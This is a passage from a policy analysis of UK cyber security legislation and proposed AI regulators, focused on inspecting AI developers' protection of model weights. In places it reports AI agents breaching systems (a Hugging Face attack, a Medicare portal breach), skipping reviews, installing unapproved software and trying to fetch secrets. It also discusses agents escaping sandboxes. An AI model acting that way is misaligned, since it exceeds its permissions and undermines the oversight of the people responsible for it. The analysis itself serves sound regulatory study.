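2. It relies on computer networks and systems to make that supply.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's service.
4. That disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on the day-to-day functioning of society.

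The regulator must consult the company and consider its objections, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. The provisions on critical suppliers apply regardless of a company's size. Narayan told MPs that size was not "a complete or perfect proxy" for risk and that these provisions were meant to cover smaller providers, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026).

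Suppose an electricity company buys access to a frontier model directly from its developer, and its engineers at first use it to summarise maintenance reports. The first two conditions are easily met, since the developer supplies the company directly and runs the model on its own servers. The third is not met, because if the model were unavailable for a day, the engineers could read the reports themselves and the electricity supply would continue.

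Two years later, the company uses an agent built on the same model to decide how to reroute power after a fault. The company has retired the old software and no longer employs enough people to do the job by hand. An attack on the developer's servers could now prolong a power cut across a region. Ofgem might reasonably conclude that the developer meets all four conditions, although the developer's security has not changed.

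The supply must be direct, so when an electricity company buys a model through a cloud company, its supplier is the cloud company rather than the developer. But a large cloud company is a regulated digital service provider, so the developer might qualify as its direct supplier. The Information Commission would then have to show that a failure at the developer could disrupt the cloud service, and that the disruption would matter to the country. This would be easier to show for a model that thousands of British organisations use than for one of the dozens in a cloud company's catalogue.

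Smith extends the argument to open-weight models, which anyone can download, but it seems much weaker there. Once the electricity company has its own copy, it no longer relies on the developer's servers, so an attack on them can't disrupt the copy. The developer may not even know that the company exists. A regulator might have a case if the company automatically installed the developer's updates, because a saboteur could plant something harmful in one. Otherwise, the security problem lies with the electricity company, which Ofgem already regulates.

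A developer could also avoid designation by refusing to sell to such customers, or by forbidding them to use its models for anything critical. It would lose little revenue if essential services made up a small part of its business. The harm to Britain would be greater, because its hospitals and power companies would have to use weaker models or do without.

### What a regulator could inspect at a critical supplier

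Designation would bring a developer under a British regulator for the service it supplies, but not obviously for everything else the company does. In the electricity example, Ofgem could justify asking about the servers that answer the customer's requests, the accounts that control those servers and how the developer installs a new version of the model.

These questions cover sabotage fairly well. If someone altered the weights on those servers, the agent might make dangerous decisions about the power supply, which is the kind of disruption that clause 12 concerns. An inspector could reasonably ask how the developer would detect such a change, and could extend the inquiry to where the developer stores the approved version.

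The Bill is less suited to theft, since an intruder who copied the weights from the same servers would not interrupt anyone's electricity. An inspector who checked those servers' access controls for sabotage risks would also be checking the controls that stop theft. But the easiest target for a thief may be a research server elsewhere in the developer's network that holds a forgotten copy of the weights. Ofgem would have little reason to look at that server, because it plays no part in supplying the electricity company.

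As under the 2018 Regulations, an inspector could argue that the research server and the customer's servers form one system if they are linked. But a developer could defeat that argument by separating the two networks, which would be good practice anyway.

The regulator would also need a standard to apply. The Bill as introduced lets regulators designate critical suppliers but leaves those suppliers' security duties to later regulations. Until ministers make those regulations, Ofgem could designate a developer as critical without being able to say what the developer must do. The regulations could explicitly include protection of model weights, provided ministers could connect it to the security of the regulated service.

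Two other parts of the Bill might give ministers more room to regulate AI developers. One lets them add new "essential activities" by regulation, without another Act, if the activity is essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society. Peers have proposed a compulsory review of which "strategically important entities" should be added, according to a UK Parliament amendment paper. Ministers might be able to argue that supplying a widely used AI model has become an essential activity. That would be harder to argue about training a new model, because nobody's daily life depends on a model the public can't yet use. The Bill's test is about what society loses when an activity stops, not the harm a thief could do with a stolen unreleased model.

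The government might also be able to put pressure on AI developers through their customers. Mondaq's explainer reports that the government proposed 64 amendments in the Lords, and that Lord Holmes said they would let ministers create a scheme that could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office. If such a scheme covered a power company's contract with an AI developer, officials could ask how the developer protects its model before deciding whether to clear the contract. The developer could still decline to answer and lose the contract, and a large American company might accept losing one British contract to keep officials away from its weights.

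### Enforcement abroad

A British regulator can fine a foreign company, but it can't enter premises in California. If a critical supplier had all its servers abroad, the regulator would have to rely on written answers, reports from specialists whom the company agreed to admit, and the threat of a fine. That threat would be most effective against developers with offices, customers and money in Britain. A company with little presence in the country can spend years contesting whether the law applies to it, as the data protection dispute with Clearview AI showed.

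Developers also have reason to worry about who would see their answers, because information about weaknesses in how they store model weights would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Telecompaper reported that the government proposed in October to limit international sharing of information under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That would exclude Britain's main adversaries but still allow sharing with about 35 countries, and one careless recipient could expose the information.

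### Objections to the clause

Smith's main objection is to the lack of scrutiny. The government tabled its first significant power over AI companies at the last stage when the Lords could make major changes, and she expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. This was too pessimistic, because MPs later held their own debate, but that debate gave some support to her objection. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident that the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her, according to Miller. Without an example ready, he was in effect asking Parliament to trust the officials who will write the regulations.

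The promised consultation is a partial answer. Technical rules about AI will need frequent changes, and Parliament couldn't keep up if it had to pass an Act for each one. However, Parliament can't normally amend regulations and very rarely rejects them, so the clause itself should settle the important choices, such as whether a developer must run tests at the government's request and who pays for them.

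Smith also fears that regulation will delay Britain's access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The difference of four percentage points is a rough guide to how many more releases Britain might miss or wait for if it copied European rules, though companies may have had other reasons for treating the two markets differently.

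The 7% figure helps her argument less. Britain had no general AI law when companies made those decisions, so the clause can't have caused them. AISI's most serious interruption, in September 2026, reportedly began with a White House request. A power to investigate incidents after they happen also gives a company little reason to delay a release, unless the regulations require tests in advance. Designating a developer as a critical supplier is more likely to cause delays, because the developer would then have continuing duties for the service it sells.

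Miller makes the opposite objection, that the duties are too weak. He argues that many businesses have no idea what their agents are doing, and "you can't lose oversight you never had." At his company, agents changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed unapproved outside software. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. None of this caused an incident, so the clause would not cover it. Under the Bill, companies could choose whether to report such near misses.

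Miller's company sells the kind of monitoring he recommends, but his examples are specific and he is right about near misses, which were the first item on Narayan's list on 12 October. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records that even before the July attack, Spencer had proposed that incident reports should cover new kinds of failure in machine-learning systems, including failures that someone had stopped in time. A developer whose agent tried and failed to reach the weight store would learn something important about its defences, but under a voluntary system it could fix the fault without telling anyone.

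A large developer may run millions of agent tasks a day, and if it had to report every forbidden action, the NCSC would receive far more reports than it could read. The regulations could set a higher threshold, such as an agent's attempt to leave a sandbox or open a file containing model weights, which would produce a manageable number of reports about the most important events. The government would still learn only of events that the company's own monitoring had detected.

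### After the Lords

The Lords agreed to add AI agents to the Bill, which then went back to the Commons. MPs debated it on a Tuesday in late November, apparently the 24th.

Days later, a cyber attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* still described the Bill as something the government planned to pass, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, published the day after the hearing, called it "upcoming". Burnham also proposed an international agreement under which independent experts could check that developers were managing the risks of their models. This is closer to a security assessment of developers than anything in the clause on AI, but he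 presented it as a goal for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 rather than a duty under the Bill.

None of the Bill's new powers was in force at the start of December 2026. Royal Assent, which turns a bill into law, would not bring them all into force at once. ADS expects the government to introduce the measures in phases, many of them only after further regulations are made. In the meantime, a British regulator that wanted to examine a developer would have to use the 2018 Regulations or data protection law.

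## Proposals for a statutory tester or a separate regulator

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. By December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill to do this. Peers, MPs and campaigners have proposed their own plans, most of which would let a public body test models or stop their release. These plans cover the security of model weights in much less detail, so Parliament could create a strong AI regulator without making anyone responsible for checking developers' security.

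### The promise of 2024

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the law would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body.

That pledge mattered for security because the companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to invest in cyber security and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. If Kyle had turned the Seoul text into law, companies might now have a legal duty in Britain to protect weights, although someone would still have had to define that duty and check compliance.

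Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the expected bill never appeared under Keir Starmer and that Andy Burnham has not revived it. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one peer complained that ministers were legislating on cyber security but "have hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety", and attributed this to a fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The abolition of the technology department probably made this harder. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned.

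The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discusses a compromise in which Parliament could give ministers interim powers and create a frontier AI regulator later. Britain may eventually need a regulator, but safety standards are immature. Giving ministers powers would be quicker than setting up a new body, but the ministers trying to attract AI companies to Britain would also decide which ones to inspect.

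### Amendments in the Lords

Without an AI bill to amend, peers turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor and independent crossbencher, tabled amendments 12, 85 and 86, connected with statutory powers for AISI. Mondaq says he did so partly because of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its account doesn't mention developers' networks, staff or stored model weights.

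The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to let AISI examine how a developer confines its agents during tests, but a weaker reason to let it examine how the developer guards its weights, because nobody stole a frontier model. How useful any statutory power would be depends on what AISI could demand. If AISI could demand only the model, its staff could measure the model's hacking skill but could not find out who else had a copy. If it could also demand access logs and lists of servers, it could start to assess the developer's security, and a right of entry would let it check whether the lists were accurate.

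Lord Birt, a former director-general of the BBC, proposed a single "Office for Cyber Resilience" to replace the patchwork of regulators. He thought the Bill was too narrow because it covered only 12 national infrastructure sectors, and his office could have recommended adding others as new threats emerged. His plan wasn't specifically about AI, but it may suit developers' security better than most of the AI proposals, because inspectors who already examined networks at banks and power companies would know what to look for at a developer. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator.

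Other amendments would have created an emergency "kill switch", letting a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life, according to Mondaq (2026). The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones argued that the government lacked a clear power to do this. Shutting down a developer's servers doesn't reveal how well the company protected them, and it has no effect on stolen copies of the weights.

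### The government's reasons for refusing

In early September Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the Lords, refused to bring AI developers into the Bill. Later that month the Cabinet Office gave reasons for rejecting the kill switch. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere".

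That is a reasonable objection to a British off switch, but it doesn't apply to security inspections. Someone who steals a model can run it anywhere, so fixing a weakness in a company's weight storage protects people in every country. The government could fairly reply that most model weights are probably stored abroad, where British inspectors have no right of entry.

The spokesperson also said that companies have "a clear responsibility" to invest in security. They do, but outsiders cannot check whether they have invested enough, and *AI Security Priorities* identified an incentive to underinvest that affects even responsible companies.

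The government also said it would continue with a long-term, "science-led" approach. AISI considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. That is a good reason for a regulator to be cautious about certifying models, but it does little to justify delaying security inspections, because inspections up to about SL3 would mostly check for well-known measures.

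In evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published by UK Parliament, the AI minister raised a different concern, that "static forms of regulation" may not suit a technology that changes so fast. An Act that listed required products would certainly become outdated quickly. But Parliament could require developers to meet an outcome, such as strict control of every copy of the weights, and leave the methods to guidance. Guidance can be revised without new legislation, as the NCSC has done several times with its Cyber Assessment Framework.

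The government has left open the possibility of changing its position. Officials told LBC that they were exploring "targeted interventions" for the most significant risks, and the clause on incidents involving AI agents followed in October.

### *Guardrails for growth*

The most detailed British plan comes from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee's inquiry began on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, and then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee agreed its report four weeks later.

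In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praise AISI's work but point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". They identify ten gaps in Britain's protections and want the government to fill them.

The Society for Computers and Law reports that the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's release, and suspend services whose risks the company could not control.

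Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they are accountable to Parliament. AISI would give ministers technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The committee wants companies and the public to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them.

Neither the report's summary nor its list of ten gaps mentions the theft of model weights or the NCSC. Five of the gaps could still be relevant to developers' security, depending on how the government drafted the law. The last column of this table is an inference.

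| Gap | What the committee recommends | Could it help protect weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators "meaningful access" | Very little, since a tester can use a model without seeing where the company keeps it |
| Verification | A regulator can require independent checks of safety claims | Yes, if a company's security promises count as safety claims |
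| Training and containment | Safeguards apply during development, and the regulator can pause high-risk training or testing | Partly |
| Incident reports | Developers must report incidents and near misses | Yes, if these include thefts and attempted thefts |
| Whistleblowers | Staff get protected channels for raising concerns | Yes, if those channels cover security |

Verification is the most promising of these proposals. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company sets its own safety thresholds and judges whether it has met them. Google DeepMind likewise judges its own compliance with the security levels it recommends. The regulator could send someone to check that compliance if the law treated the levels as safety claims, but a law limited to claims about a model's behaviour would not cover how Google stores its model weights.

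A law that covered companies' promises would also need minimum requirements. Otherwise, a company could avoid an embarrassing result by promising less. A developer that claimed SL3 and missed by one control would look worse than one that promised only "appropriate" protection.

The recommendation on training and containment is about preventing AI agents from escaping, which is a different danger from intruders breaking in. A strict limit on outgoing traffic can help with both, because it can stop an agent from copying the weights to an outside server and slow down a thief. But an inspector concerned only with agents might examine the test environment without checking how the company vets its engineers.

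The regulator's strongest powers are also poorly suited to improving security. Banning a model's release doesn't protect it from theft, because the weights already exist and an unreleased model may be the most valuable kind to steal. A pause in training would stop the company from producing a more capable model before it had secured its servers, but for most security faults a regulator would need to order a repair by a fixed date. Parliament could add that power to the Bill, with suspension as a last resort for a company that ignored the order.

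The recommended protection for whistleblowers could improve security. An engineer who made a careless copy of the weights, or a colleague who noticed, knows where the copy is, whereas an outside assessor may need weeks to find it. SCL reports that former employees described contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. A protected route to the regulator would cost little and could lead inspectors to weaknesses missing from the company's inventory.

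### A regulator for everything

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes MPs and peers, had already called for a new regulator in September. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee wants one independent statutory body to oversee AI companies, receive concerns from the public, set codes of practice and impose sanctions. The committee noted that no British regulator can test an AI system before release or block its release if the risks are unacceptable.

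The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, among other subjects. It proposes a body that would deal with the whole supply chain, with stricter duties for higher-risk systems. The same body might therefore investigate both a biased recruitment tool and the storage of Gemini's weights. A single body would be easier for the public to find, but developers' security would have to compete for money and staff with problems that affect far more people every day.

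Other proposals for a dedicated regulator focus on models. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports that a research group called for a regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it identifies harm. ControlAI proposes an independent regulator built on AISI. It also drafted a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, introduced the bill in September, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

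### Burnham's answer

The government normally has two months to reply to a committee, and Burnham had not formally answered *Guardrails for growth* when he gave evidence to a group of committee chairs on 30 November, 12 days after its publication. But Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, questioned him about the same problems.

According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister quoted a letter in which AISI warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He then set out four principles for an international agreement. Under one of them, independent experts would check on developers and be "potentially embedded within the AI labs".

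An embedded expert could learn what an annual inspector would miss, such as how often researchers copy model weights to finish an experiment before a deadline. But the expert's account would be another target for thieves, and someone who spends two years among a company's engineers may become reluctant to criticise them. Short postings and limited access would reduce both risks.

Another of Burnham's principles was that developers should keep models out of the hands of "bad actors". These presumably include foreign intelligence services that steal models, so the NCSC could use this principle to argue for security checks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises details of new international standards from AISI before the G20 summit in Miami, and AISI could include requirements for protecting model weights in them.

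For now, Burnham is leaving evaluation voluntary. Downing Street says he is "offering the expertise" of AISI to companies that want independent evaluation of their models.

### Three ways to arrange the work

The table compares three ways ministers could divide the work if they made security assessments compulsory. Lord Tarassenko's amendments and ControlAI's proposal point towards a stronger AISI. The business committee wants a separate regulator that could use either AISI's expertise or outside evaluators. The option using private assessors would extend the NCSC's existing schemes and is not a published government plan.

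| Arrangement | Who orders the assessment | Who carries it out | Who acts if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI with legal powers | AISI | AISI, with the NCSC's help | AISI, through fines or the courts |
| Separate regulator with AISI's help | The regulator | AISI and NCSC specialists | The regulator |
| Private assessors | A regulator | Firms vetted by the NCSC | The regulator |

Australia is planning something close to a separate regulator with an expert institute. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator would fine companies that broke mandatory safety and security rules, refused independent checks or were slow to report cyber incidents. Australia's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government announced the plan after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and officials didn't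 learn of it until September.

California is closer to the private model. Its governor has signed laws on independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In November the governor published recommendations that would go further by requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

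### Independence

AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, which works closely with the prime minister. Suppose its inspectors found, a week before a developer was due to announce a large British data centre, that the company had lost track of several copies of its best model. Ministers might want to delay the finding. Parliament could protect AISI by giving it its own board and a duty to report serious findings, but it would then have most of the features of a separate regulator.

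A separate regulator whose chief had a fixed term could resist that pressure better. Ministers would still limit its independence by setting its budget and, under the business committee's plan, deciding how much risk it should tolerate.

Private assessors are less exposed to pressure from ministers, but more exposed to pressure from the developers that hire them. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but readers of the redacted version can't tell. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by choosing the assessor itself, receiving the full report and paying for it through a levy on developers. Developers could then not deny an assessor its next contract because of an unfavourable report.

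### Candour and secrecy

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If AISI could fine companies, their engineers would probably speak to a lawyer before telling AISI's researchers where they suspected a weakness.

Britain separates investigation from enforcement in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed and doesn't assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules. A separate AI regulator could protect AISI's relationships with companies in the same way, but only if the law limited what AISI passed on, because companies would quickly notice if everything they told its researchers reached enforcement officers.

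An Australian parliamentary committee has suggested that when companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators should not be able to use that information to impose penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate for themselves. A similar limit would be useful in Britain, where a developer could report the theft of part of its model's weights without giving the regulator evidence for a fine. If the regulator's own investigation then found that the company had ignored repeated warnings about a server, it could fine the company based on those findings.

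The need for secrecy is a reason to choose the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ and so isn't covered by the Freedom of Information Act. The Cabinet Office and most regulators are covered, and must rely on the Act's exemptions to withhold information. Those exemptions would probably protect a plan of a facility that stores model weights, but a developer might want more certainty. A new law could make it a crime to disclose inspection reports without permission.

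Using private firms would create more places from which someone could steal a report, so the regulator could copy GovAssure's ban on reviewers keeping data on their own networks or devices. The regulator would keep only the results and the repair deadlines. It could later publish the level of attacker that the company's defences could resist, unless this would direct an attacker to an unrepaired fault.

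### Skills

Any of these bodies would have trouble finding enough specialists. A separate regulator would have to compete with AISI for some of the same people, or borrow them. But if an AISI researcher helped a company with its safeguards and then inspected it for the regulator a few months later, that would undo the separation that made the company willing to talk to AISI.

The NCSC knows more about networks and hostile states, but it is busy. Burnham said that organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to it in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Its specialists might have to postpone routine inspections of three or four developers to help a hospital recover from an attack.

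Private firms could supply more staff, but few of the testers vetted by the NCSC will have worked on an accelerator cluster. The NCSC and AISI could set an examination on such systems and allow only firms that passed to assess developers. That would take time, though less than building a new public inspectorate. Australia's main professional body for technology workers raised the same problem with its government's plan, asking of the testers, "Where are those people in the plan?"

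The most workable arrangement is probably a small regulator that orders assessments and enforces repairs, with private firms doing most of the routine inspection and the NCSC handling the parts that require secret intelligence. AISI would advise on which models are dangerous enough to need the strictest protection. It would keep its present relationship with developers because it wouldn't have to inspect or punish them.

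### Companies outside Britain

None of these arrangements would solve the problem of regulating developers based abroad. The business committee accepts that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". A British regulator's main threat would be to stop a company from selling its models in Britain.

That threat could work on a company with a lot of British business. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer makes a profit of £150 million a year in Britain and would have to spend a one-off £200 million to meet the regulator's security standard. It would recover the cost in 16 months, so it would have a good commercial reason to stay. But the events of September 2026 suggest that the US government might forbid the company to admit British inspectors. In that case, the company would probably leave the British market rather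 than defy its own government.

The Australian committee suggested another way around the problem, which was to let companies that train their models elsewhere meet its requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. A British regulator could similarly accept an inspection by an American body if the inspectors used an agreed standard and told the regulator whether the company had passed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count AISI-like organisations in ten other countries. Most probably have no more experience than AISI of inspecting a company's networks, so they would have to learn how before Britain could rely on their results.

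California may be a more useful partner than most foreign governments because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered there. If the state required them to hire a verification organisation, and its inspectors examined how the companies protect model weights, a British regulator could make sharing the conclusions a condition of selling in Britain. The NCSC could suggest questions in advance. But California would decide whether the inspections included weights. The published summary of the governor's recommendations covers safety testing, incident reports, shutdown and limits on AI that improves itself, but not theft.
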